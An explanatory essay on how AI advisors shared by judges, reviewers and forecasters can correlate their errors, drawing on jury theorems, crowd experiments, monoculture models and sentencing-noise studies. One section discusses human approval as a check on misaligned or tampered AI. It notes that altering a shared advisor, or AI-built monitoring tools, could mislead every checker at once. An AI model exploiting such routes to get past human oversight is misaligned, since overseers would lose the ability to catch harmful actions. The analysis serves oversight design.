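# Shared AI Advisors and the Independence of Human Checkers

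## What several independent checkers add to a decision

Institutions often put an important decision before several people. Panels of judges hear appeals, juries decide criminal charges, two or three reviewers assess a scientific manuscript, and analysts in different offices study a foreign government's plans. Each of these people is a *checker*, someone whose judgment an institution seeks, usually along with others', before a decision takes effect. Extra checkers take time and money, but the usual reason for having them is that people make different mistakes and notice different things, so a group can catch what any one member would miss.

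Many professionals now consult AI models, and a few companies supply most of them. When several checkers of the same matter consult the same model or similar ones, they have a *shared advisor*, and a mistake in its advice can reach all of them. The panel can lose some of the variety that justified having it, even if each checker uses the advice sensibly and becomes more accurate as a result. This problem is distinct from the familiar worry that a person will rely too heavily on a machine.

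How much can be lost depends on how the checkers' errors are related. *Error correlation* is the degree to which two checkers are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Checkers have *independence* when knowing one checker's error would not help an observer who already knows the case predict another's. The loss also depends on the *aggregation rule*, which is the method for combining separate judgments into one decision, such as majority vote, averaging, or a veto that any checker can use.

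### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first theorem on the subject in 1785. In it, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so that learning that one voter was right does not change the probability that another was. Under these assumptions, as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is correct rises and approaches one.

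Even a small group can gain a lot from majority voting. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such voters, it is right about 92% of the time, because at least six must err on the same question for the majority to be wrong, and unrelated errors seldom coincide that often. The majority does worse than its members when each is right less than half the time: if each of the eleven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

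The weak point in the case for several checkers is the assumption that their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people can make related errors even when they do not influence one another. A secret ballot stops one vote from affecting the next, but it does not remove common causes, such as a witness everybody heard, a method everybody learned, or a hot and noisy room. These usually make errors go together, because one person's mistake suggests that the evidence was misleading, which makes the others more likely to be wrong as well.

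Shared causes of error make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose that in five trials out of six the witnesses are honest, and each of eleven jurors has an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict. In the remaining trial a convincing witness lies, and each juror has only a 20% chance of being right. Overall, each juror is still right 70% of the time, as before, but the majority is now right in a little under 83% of trials instead of 92%. Adding jurors hardly helps, since a large jury is almost certain to be wrong whenever the witness lies. A jury of a thousand would be right in five trials out of six, slightly less often than five jurors with unrelated errors. In *Odds Law*, a mathematical study of how to build reliable decisions from unreliable problem-solvers, Aksu (2026) proves more generally that shared causes of error keep a committee's error rate above some minimum exactly when they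 can make the committee less accurate than chance.

An observer who knows that the witness lied learns nothing more about one juror from another's mistake, so in that sense the jurors are independent. But their errors correlate across trials because they all face the same hard cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a fundamental tension. Votes become independent once we account for everything the voters have in common, but then there are some cases in which most voters will probably be wrong. If we leave those common factors out, the voters look competent on average, but their errors correlate. The entry therefore gives up the claim that huge groups are infallible and keeps the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. For a panel of checkers, part of the correlation comes with the case, and no procedure will remove it. The rest comes from things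 the checkers share but don't need to share, such as a conversation before the vote or a common advisor.

### Averages

Some decisions rest on a number, such as a sum in damages or a forecast of growth, and the natural aggregation rule is then an average. An exact identity governs this case:

*squared error of the crowd's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates*

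The variance measures how spread out the estimates are, as the average squared distance from their own mean. For example, suppose the true value is 100 and the four estimates are 70, 90, 120 and 140, which have a mean of 105.

| Estimate | Error against 100 | Squared error | Distance from the mean, 105 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −30 | 900 | −35 | 1,225 |
| 90 | −10 | 100 | −15 | 225 |
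| 120 | +20 | 400 | +15 | 225 |
| 140 | +40 | 1,600 | +35 | 1,225 |
| Average | | 750 | | 725 |

The group's estimate missed by 5, so its squared error was 25, which is 750 − 725. No individual came closer than 10. The group did well because two people guessed low and two guessed high, so most of the error cancelled.

Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's mean, plus the difference between the mean and the truth. Squaring these errors and averaging them across the group eliminates the cross terms, because differences from a mean add up to zero. The identity therefore follows from algebra alone and holds even if the estimates are biased or not independent. So the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, but the mean can still be far from the truth.

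The equation also does not show that more diversity means more accuracy, although people often read it that way because diversity is subtracted from the average individual error. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, point out that the two terms do not change independently, because a change that spreads the estimates will usually change the individual errors as well. In the example, if the person who said 140 says 180 instead, the variance rises from 725 to 1,725, but the average squared individual error rises from 750 to 1,950, so the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 225.

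Nobre and Fontanari also tested the popular reading on students at the University of São Paulo. They asked 105 to guess the number of candies in a jar and another 139 to guess the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book.

| Task | True value | Mean estimate | Error of the mean | Share of individuals that the mean beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candies in a jar | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | 70% |
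| Length of a paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | 85% |
| Pages in a book | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | 63% |

They then drew 10,000 random groups at each of several sizes from the candy guesses, and found that groups with more spread did not have more accurate averages. The correlation between spread and the group's error ran from −0.005 for groups of ten to 0.07 for groups of sixty. For the paper strip it moved from 0.28 to −0.11 as the groups grew, which is too weak to be useful. Bigger groups judged the strip better, but for the candies a group of five had the best chance of landing within 5% of the truth, and a single random student had a better chance than any group of twenty or more. Most students had guessed low, so the averages of larger groups clustered more tightly around a number that was too low.

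Drawing groups from one pool of guesses weakens this test because the groups overlap. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, avoided this by using separate forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. When those forecasts were more spread out, the crowd's error was *larger*. One likely reason is that hard questions increase both spread and error. Forecasts a year ahead were about four times as dispersed as forecasts for the current quarter, and about three times less accurate. Across almost 10,000 forecasts, the average was more accurate than every individual less than 2% of the time, and more accurate than most of them less than 70% of the time.

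So the spread of opinion on a panel doesn't by itself prove that the panel is working well or badly. By the identity, if something makes estimates more alike, the crowd gets worse when the variance falls by more than the average squared individual error does, and better when the variance falls by less.

### Counting correlated checkers

Correlation can be turned into a head count. Suppose that *n* people make estimates with equally large random errors, and that any two of them have error correlation *r*. The *effective number of checkers* is

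*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

and it gives the number of people with wholly unrelated errors whose average would be as reliable as this group's. The formula comes from the variance of an average. With unrelated errors, averaging *n* people divides the variance of one person's error by *n*; correlation multiplies what is left by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*.

For eleven people, the effective number is 5.5 at *r* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *r* = 0.5. Most of the loss therefore occurs at low correlations, since one that many people would call weak halves the panel's effective size. Adding members helps little because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.5, a panel of 101 is equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent people.

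The formula counts only random scatter and leaves out any bias that everybody shares on every question, like the students' habit of guessing low. It is also only a rough guide for majority votes. The eleven jurors with the occasional lying witness have an error correlation of about 0.24, which gives an effective number of 3.3. Their majority vote is right just under 83% of the time, compared with 78% for three jurors with unrelated errors and 84% for five, so the formula slightly underestimates their effective number.

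### Three kinds of diversity

So far, "diversity" has meant that the checkers' errors cancel. Diversity in this sense matters when every checker answers the same question and the institution combines the answers by vote or average. The word has two other common uses, and the mathematics above does not apply to either.

A panel is often valuable because one member notices a problem that the others miss. If one reviewer spots that a trial had no proper control group, that is enough, provided the others listen. If each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of spotting a given flaw, at least one of five reviewers will find it 83% of the time. If all five look in the same places, the figure stays at 30%. The decision rule here is closer to a veto, since a majority vote would lose the benefit of one reviewer finding what the others missed.

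Independence is worth even more under a rule that requires every checker to approve. Aksu shows that each independent check multiplies the odds that a piece of work is sound by a fixed ratio: the chance that the checker passes sound work, divided by the chance that the checker passes unsound work. Say that a manuscript has even odds of being sound, and that each reviewer passes 90% of sound manuscripts and 30% of unsound ones. The ratio is three. One approval brings the odds to 3 to 1, and three independent approvals bring them to 27 to 1. If the three reviewers always make the same mistakes, however, three approvals are worth exactly as much as one, and the odds stay at 3 to 1. The editor sees three signatures either way. (Independent checks have a price of their own: only 73% of sound manuscripts would get past all three reviewers.)

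People on a panel may also have *differing values*. Three judges can agree on every fact about an offender and still disagree about how to weigh mercy against deterrence. The candy jar held 636 candies, but the judges' question may have no correct answer against which to measure error. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative "the main metaphysical assumption" of such theorems. Some philosophers hold that value judgments can be correct too, and for them the theorems might still apply. On any other view, a panel whose members come to weigh things alike represents fewer outlooks than before but is neither more nor less accurate. Whether losing those outlooks matters depends on why the institution wanted a mixed panel.

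### When people see one another's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied what happens to a group when its members learn what the others think. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006. Each student sat in a cubicle, answered every question five times, and was paid for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, students saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers, depending on the question.

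The researchers used the geometric mean, which damps extreme values, because a few wild guesses had inflated the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean was 838 murders and the geometric mean 174, against a true figure of 198. Seeing others' answers sharply reduced the spread of estimates but did not significantly improve the group's accuracy. The true figure also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. Enclosing it took roughly one more person on each side than in groups that saw nothing, and the shift was greater when students saw only the average. The students also grew more confident. An outsider consulting such a group would find close agreement and high confidence, neither of which reflected a better collective answer.

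The identity for averages adds something to this result. If the variance falls and the crowd's error stays put, the average individual error must have fallen too. Let the four people in the earlier example each move halfway towards their common mean of 105. Their estimates become 87.5, 97.5, 112.5 and 122.5; the variance drops from 725 to about 181, the average squared individual error drops from 750 to about 206, and the crowd still misses by 5. Everybody's advice has become more alike, the typical member is better informed, and the average has neither gained nor lost. (An AI advisor that pulled all four towards a number of its own would move the mean as well.)

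*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) contrasts the Zurich result with earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment that helps explain when this happens. They arranged online volunteers in networks of forty and asked them to estimate things like the calories in a meal or the share of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Each person answered once alone, then twice more after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to in the network.

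In one arrangement everyone had four neighbours, so nobody had special influence. The spread of answers fell by more than two fifths, much as in Zurich, but the error of the group's mean also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with improvements in twelve of the thirteen networks. Groups that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's barely changed. The mean improved because people whose first answers were far off tended to revise them more than accurate people did, which moved the mean towards the accurate answers. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for how far each person stood from the neighbours' average. An improvement of about a tenth would be easy to miss in groups as small as those in Zurich, where the collective error also fell slightly, so the two experiments may conflict less than they seem to.

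In the other arrangement, a star, one randomly chosen person was connected to everyone else, and the others saw only that person's answer. The error of the group's mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's first estimate lay in the direction of the truth from that mean, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it lay in the other direction. Past accuracy would not have helped anyone pick a reliable centre, because accuracy on one kind of question was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on another (the average correlations were about 0.04 and 0.03). A shared advisor is in much the same position as the central person, although a good one might be right far more consistently than a random volunteer.

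Even so, equal influence is not always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network depends on how the first answers are distributed. When these clustered fairly evenly around a middle value, groups did better with influence spread among their members. When a few answers were far too high, as with the Swiss murders, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. This is because a plain average gives an absurd guess full weight, whereas an influential person, if chosen at random, is unlikely to be the one who made it.

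## The case that a shared advisor turns many checkers into one

People who worry about shared advisors expect a panel that consults one to keep the same number of members but lose most of its independent judgments. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study of AI forecasting, Spiro (2026) describes a crowd whose diversity shrinks from that of many independent minds to that of a few correlated models. The essay *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* makes a similar point about everyday advice, saying that a handful of models now do the work of many different consultants, although each conversation may still feel special to the person having it.

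The worry applies even without bad advice or careless people. In the earlier example, the true value was 100, and four people estimated 70, 90, 120 and 140. Suppose an advisor now tells each of them 115, and each moves their estimate halfway towards it.

| | Before advice | After advice | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 70 | 92.5 | 900 | 56 |
| Second person | 90 | 102.5 | 100 | 6 |
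| Third person | 120 | 117.5 | 400 | 306 |
| Fourth person | 140 | 127.5 | 1,600 | 756 |
| Average of the four | | | 750 | 281 |
| The crowd's mean | 105 | 110 | 25 | 100 |

All four people end up closer to the truth, and their average squared error falls from 750 to about 281. But the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 100, because the variance of their estimates falls by more than their average squared error does. In an experiment by Fügener and colleagues, individuals also did better while groups did worse.

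The advisor was off by 15, which was closer than three of the four people but further off than the crowd, which missed by 5. A person who cares only about being right has no reason to stop halfway to the advisor's answer of 115, because the average individual error is lowest when everybody moves about four fifths of the way there. At that point, the crowd's squared error has reached 174.

If the advisor had given any figure between 85 and 105, moving halfway would have left the crowd at least as accurate as before. Its figure of 115 did harm because the crowd's estimate was already too high and the advisor's was higher still. Spiro gives a reason to expect this. Models learn from what people have written, so they tend to overestimate the things that people overestimate. Someone with a biased opinion might change it after talking to a colleague who disagrees, but a model with the same bias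 will confirm it.

### Four routes to correlated errors

The four people in the example made more similar judgments because they heard the same answer. Checkers who share an advisor can also pick up the same framing of the question, repeat the same omissions or work from the same draft, and these influences are harder to notice than a shared answer.

Suppose three reviewers of a drug trial ask a model how to assess it, and all are advised to check the sample size and the statistics. They may disagree about the statistics, but none asks whether the trial measured anything that matters to patients. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) describes a similar concern that Messeri and Crockett raised about AI in research. A tool's design includes choices about how to make a question measurable, which sources to consult and how to rank the results,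 and users can adopt those choices without knowing that anyone made them. Messeri and Crockett call the result an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers think they are exploring every option while they converge on a few. An editor who sees the three reviewers arguing could similarly mistake their disagreement for a sign of independence.

Omissions matter most when a panel's job is to notice things. The five independent reviewers in the earlier example each found 30% of flaws alone and 83% between them. If they all use a model that lists 60% of flaws, and check only what is on the list, each reviewer finds twice as many flaws as before, but the panel finds 60% instead of 83%. If they also kept looking for themselves as carefully as before, the panel would find 93%, so the harm comes from reviewers giving up their own search. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models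 on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) describe a related effect in memory, which they predict models will have on millions of people at once. People who recall an event together reinforce the details that somebody mentions and forget the ones that nobody does.

A draft combines all of these. If each checker asks the same model to draft an assessment and then edits it, the conclusion, the order of the reasons and the gaps may all survive the editing, so five assessments can be worded differently and still contain the same judgment. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which people writing with a model often accepted a continuation that seemed "good enough" instead of composing their own.

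### How a better algorithm can make decisions worse

*Monoculture* is reliance by many decision-makers on the same model, or on models that fail alike. The word comes from farming, where a single crop variety does well until a disease arrives that can kill all of it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Many people had assumed that sharing an algorithm would improve decisions in normal times, at the risk of collective failure after a shock.

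In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are unrelated to those of the other firm's evaluator, or it can use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The figures below show the average value of the person a firm hires under the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use.

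| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 1.236, when each could have had 1.241 without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

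The loss comes from the firm that hires second. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the same ranking the first firm used. If that ranking badly underrated the best candidate, both firms miss that person, whereas a separate evaluator would have given the candidate a second chance. In this example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when they use their own evaluators.

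The general theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that an independent ranking has value. This means that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm choosing second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these assumptions, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would hire better people without it.

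The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. A firm whose rival uses it would rather use its own evaluator, because a fresh look is valuable. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would rather use the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. By the second assumption, a firm using its own evaluator does better if its rival gives up the algorithm too, so at this accuracy both firms would be better off with their own evaluators than sharing the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer to adopt it, even though they would still be better off with their own evaluators.

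The loss can be very small, about 4% in one case that Kleinberg and Raghavan work out with three candidates and normally distributed errors. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also found a commonly used ranking model in which sharing makes no difference, and a case with fifteen candidates in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. If the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone gains. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

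The theorem does not apply directly to checkers on a panel, because they are not competing to hire anyone. A fresh look is still valuable, though, as Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate with a single committee that has two posts to fill. Under their first assumption, the committee should hire its top choice, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch instead of hiring the original runner-up. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics had supposed, but they find the loss of the wisdom of crowds a more compelling objection than most. Several different algorithms together provide more information than one that is about as good as each of them, although a single system that combined them all could do at least as well, if someone could build it.

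### Models built from the same parts

Two checkers who use different products may still share an advisor if the products have a common origin. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea of monoculture to systems that share training data or a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. They predicted that systems with shared components would tend to fail the same people.

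To test this, they divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are unrelated, both would fail the same 1% of people. If both actually fail 3%, the ratio is 3.

In one set of experiments, researchers used German credit records and US census data to train models for several prediction tasks. They trained the models either on the same sample of people or on separate samples from the same population. Models trained on the same people generally had more failures in common, though not in every comparison. Their error rates were almost the same as those of the other models, so an institution that tested each one for accuracy would not have noticed the shared failures.

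The results for foundation models were mixed. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models adapted from CLIP, a foundation model for images, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch had learned the quirks of one small dataset. Among the systems that shared a foundation model, those that left it unchanged and added only a simple final step had the most failures in common, for both images and text. How alike two products' failures are therefore depends partly on how developers adapt the foundation model they share.

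### When everyone reasons the same way

Sourati and colleagues are concerned with how people reason as well as with the answers they reach. They argue that groups solve problems better when their members use different methods and picture the problem differently. Citing a 2004 paper by Hong and Page, they say such groups "consistently outperform" groups made up of the most able individuals, though the paper's title uses the weaker phrase "can outperform." If Sourati and colleagues are right, a group can get worse at solving problems even as every member's own reasoning improves.

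Models could reduce this variety because their training favours common patterns over rare ones and because a few of them serve hundreds of millions of people. Books and schools also spread standard methods, but people have to learn and adapt those methods before using them, whereas a model can supply the finished reasoning. What people write after using a model becomes training data for later models, which reinforces the pattern. Sourati and colleagues accept that some standardization can help, since people who think very differently find it harder to communicate and coordinate.

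Fazelpour and colleagues simulated how a community of researchers might lose this capacity. Each of the 100 simulated researchers had a strategy of twenty yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice depended on others. The researchers could experiment, copy a more successful neighbour, or ask an AI system. It recommended the most successful researcher's answers for ten of the choices, regardless of what the researcher asking had chosen for the other ten.

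With the system available, the diversity of strategies during the search fell by 25% on average. Research improved faster at first, but the community could settle on a good strategy before anyone had found a better one. The researchers also spent time on recommendations that didn't suit the rest of their work. Communities kept a small benefit when their members could explore only five of the twenty choices themselves, but when members could explore fifteen, the early gains often turned into losses, so the most capable communities faced the greatest risk. The system helped most when the ten choices it covered had little to do with the other ten and researchers used it in moderation.

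Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, modelled the feedback between people and AI systems. In their model, everyone starts with one piece of independent information, then repeatedly averages their neighbours' beliefs with the output of an AI system, which is itself an average of people's current beliefs. If the system updates quickly, it learns mostly from beliefs it has already influenced, and it gives some groups' views too much weight. Practically no weighting of its training data would then improve learning across the range of societies they considered, although some weightings would if the system updated slowly enough. Separate systems that each learned about one topic from a local group improved learning even when they updated quickly.

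### When the checkers are there to catch the AI

Institutions ask people to confirm irreversible steps, such as deleting records or releasing a large payment, partly in case an AI system is mistaken, misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or tampered with. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) reports that many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against AI risks. Requiring several people to agree is meant to make it harder for one failure to cause harm. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) states that such arrangements are valuable because more things must go wrong before a harmful action gets through unnoticed, but that human checks can fail when enough people share a blind spot.

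A shared advisor can turn many checkers into one. Suppose that three people must all approve a step, and that each would independently approve a harmful one 10% of the time. A harmful step then gets past all three once in a thousand times. Now suppose they share an advisor that is sound 95% of the time. When it is sound, each person approves a harmful step only 5% of the time, but when it is faulty, each does so 80% of the time. Each person's overall error rate falls to just under 9%, yet the harmful step now gets past all three about once in 39 times, because a single fault misleads them all together.

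Sharing an advisor matters more for misalignment and tampering than for ordinary mistakes. An attacker has to deceive three independent checkers separately, but could mislead all three by altering an advisor they share. If the advisor is another copy of the model that proposed the step, whatever made the proposal harmful could also make the advice wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines an argument that Google DeepMind's models could not secretly work against their overseers, warns that many copies of one model can share the same failures. It adds that if AI systems help build the tools that later monitor AI, attackers can target the oversight itself, which is then no longer an independent safeguard.

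### What the harm requires

According to Spiro, shared advice does this kind of damage only if the advisors make systematic errors, different models share those errors, and people absorb them.

If a model makes the same error every time anyone asks, five checkers who each ask it separately will all receive that error, and it will not cancel out. Their errors would tend to cancel if the model's errors were random and changed from one conversation to the next.

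Checkers who all rely on the same AI model share its errors, whether or not other models make the same ones. An institution could restore much of the lost independence by giving each checker a model from a different company if those models failed on different questions, but Spiro found that the errors of three leading companies' models were strongly correlated.

People must also adopt the advisor's errors. Checkers who ignored the advice, or reliably recognized when it was wrong, would remain as independent as before. Spiro found no sign of adoption on a platform for skilled forecasters, though the test could easily have missed a small effect. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after discussing a range of decisions with an AI model, and answers to questions with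 a correct solution became more accurate.

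## The case that convergence is a gain, or that little independence is lost

The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found may not be a loss. One view is that it is a gain, because people who do the same job disagree far too much and most of their disagreement is error. Another is that checkers never had much independence, so a shared advisor can take little of it away.

### Disagreement as noise

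In their newspaper essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define bias as the average of a set of errors and noise as their variability. In one study they cite, 208 US federal judges sentenced the same sixteen hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was seven years, but the sentences that two randomly chosen judges gave for the same crime differed by more than three and a half years on average.

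Bias and noise add to total error in the same way, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise*. This follows from the identity for averages, since the individuals' average squared error is the crowd's squared error plus the variance. For the four people in the earlier example, before any advice, that was 25 plus 725. An institution that averages their estimates therefore has a squared error of 25, while one that asks one person chosen at random should expect 750, almost all of it from noise. If all four adopted the advisor's figure, which was 15 too high, the squared error would be 225 in either case. That is nine times the squared error from averaging, but less than a third of what is expected from one person chosen at random. The same advice can therefore harm an institution that averages its members' estimates and help one whose members decide alone.

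In many courts, an offender's sentence depends partly on which judge happens to hear the case. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) had fifty federal judges pass sentence on the same case files. In one case the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In sixteen of the twenty cases chosen as typical, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison.

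Busy judges may not think hard about a hypothetical offender, so the disagreement found in studies like these could reflect inattention. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2025), by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett, avoids this problem by using a Polish judicial exam. Each of 232 candidates had 390 minutes to sentence the same defendant from a court file of over 100 pages, and the result affected their careers. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years.

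Real cases can also show disparity if a court assigns them to judges at random. TRAC, a US research organization that analyses government data, explains in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* that each judge who hears enough cases then gets a similar mix. Differences in the merits of the cases therefore can't account for large gaps between judges in the same court. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports such a gap in San Francisco, where the most generous judge granted 97.1% of asylum applications and the least generous 4.8%. Outcomes can also depend on which judges are assigned when several hear a case together. *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes* (Copus and Hübert, 2025) estimates that at least 38% of cases in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, could come out differently before a different panel.

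If two judges would punish the same act very differently, bringing their sentences closer together seems fairer even before anyone knows which judge is right. The United States has already tried to do this without AI. Yang (2025), in *Inter-Judge Disparities After Booker*, recalls that the federal judge Marvin Frankel called his colleagues' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable", and that the federal Sentencing Guidelines were a response to such disparities. An advisor that every judge consulted might have a similar effect.

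### Agreement on the wrong answer

If the advisor is right, agreement is the desired result, since people who all give the correct answer have no errors to correlate. But agreement is weak evidence that the advisor is right. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges in the United States granted 38.2% of asylum applications in August 2024 and 5.5% in June 2026, which made their decisions much more uniform. If judges grant a share *p* of applications and courts assign cases at random, two randomly chosen judges can disagree on at most 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, and this maximum fell from 47% to 10% over the period.

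The outcome of an asylum case now depends less on which judge hears it, but we can't tell from these figures whether the decisions got better or worse. Part of the change came from turnover. Over two fiscal years, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, and the government hired replacements. Judges who stayed also changed. Of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start. TRAC notes that the mix of cases and current immigration policy also affect denial rates.

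An advisor can also add noise of its own. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions. Suttle and a colleague, David Lillis, looked for a more systematic fault by having AI models judge real appeals on which the original judges had split, with other models arguing each side. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judging model, even though the researchers had assigned the sides at random. Judges who all relied on such a model might decide similar cases more consistently, but they might also all lean towards whichever party could afford the better argument.

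### Steadier people or a shared opinion

"Noise" covers differences within one person as well as differences between people. Kahneman and colleagues mention that mood, fatigue and even the weather can affect a judge's sentencing, and that some judges are generally more severe than others. Removing the variation within each person has a very different effect on a panel from replacing several people's opinions with one.

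Suppose three analysts each estimate a number and their institution takes the average. Each analyst's error combines a lasting part, which comes from a settled opinion, and a random part that changes from day to day. Each part has a variance of 100, and all the parts are independent of one another.

| | Expected squared error of each analyst | Expected squared error of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
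| Before any help | 200 | 67 |
| Scatter removed, each analyst keeps their own opinion | 100 | 33 |
| Scatter removed, all three take the advisor's opinion | 100 | 100 |

The advisor's opinion here is exactly as accurate as each analyst's own. Both kinds of help halve the error of each analyst, so a trial that scored the analysts one at a time could not tell them apart. But one halves the panel's error and the other raises it by half. (Some procedures aim to steady people without giving them all the same opinion.)

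It is hard to say whether the noise in judges' sentencing comes mostly from settled opinions or from passing moods. In the study of 208 judges, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), the facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and the general severity of individual judges another 21%. Most of the rest came from judges giving different weight to particular facts, above all to whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud. These differences look like settled opinions, but the interviewers met each judge only once, so a judge having a bad afternoon could have been mistaken for a severe one. Partridge and Eldridge, by contrast, found very few judges who were consistently severe or lenient, and no pattern that explained why the same judge was harsh in one case and mild in the next.

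Some of the disagreement may not be error. Clancy and colleagues also asked judges what they wanted a sentence to achieve, and in most of the sixteen cases no single aim, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, had majority support. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* argues that a difference between judges is not always an unwarranted disparity, because justice also requires the discretion to weigh everything about a case. Someone who puts equal treatment first can reply that an offender's punishment should not depend on a judge's philosophy, but then somebody must choose the philosophy that judges will share. Under the reform Clancy and colleagues were writing about, a commission would choose it within limits set by the legislature, whereas judges who share an AI advisor could adopt its priorities without anyone having chosen them.

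### What people already had in common

Shared AI advisors may take away little independence, because people shared sources long before chatbots. Colleagues often went to similar schools, read the same newspapers, used the same search engine and learned the same professional doctrine. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues group models with writing, print and internet search, as technologies that give people access to information other people have created. Models also learned many of their biases from human text, so a person who adopts one of these biases may only be adopting what people already believed. Spiro found that forecasters' biases already resembled the models' before ChatGPT came out.

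Spiro, citing earlier research, puts the usual error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose a shared advisor raises the correlation in a panel of three to 0.5, giving the panel an effective size of 1.5 independent people. That is a loss of 50% if the members' errors were uncorrelated beforehand, 40% if their correlation was 0.1, and 20% if it was 0.3. Even a 20% loss matters, but comparing an AI-assisted panel with a perfectly independent one overstates the damage.

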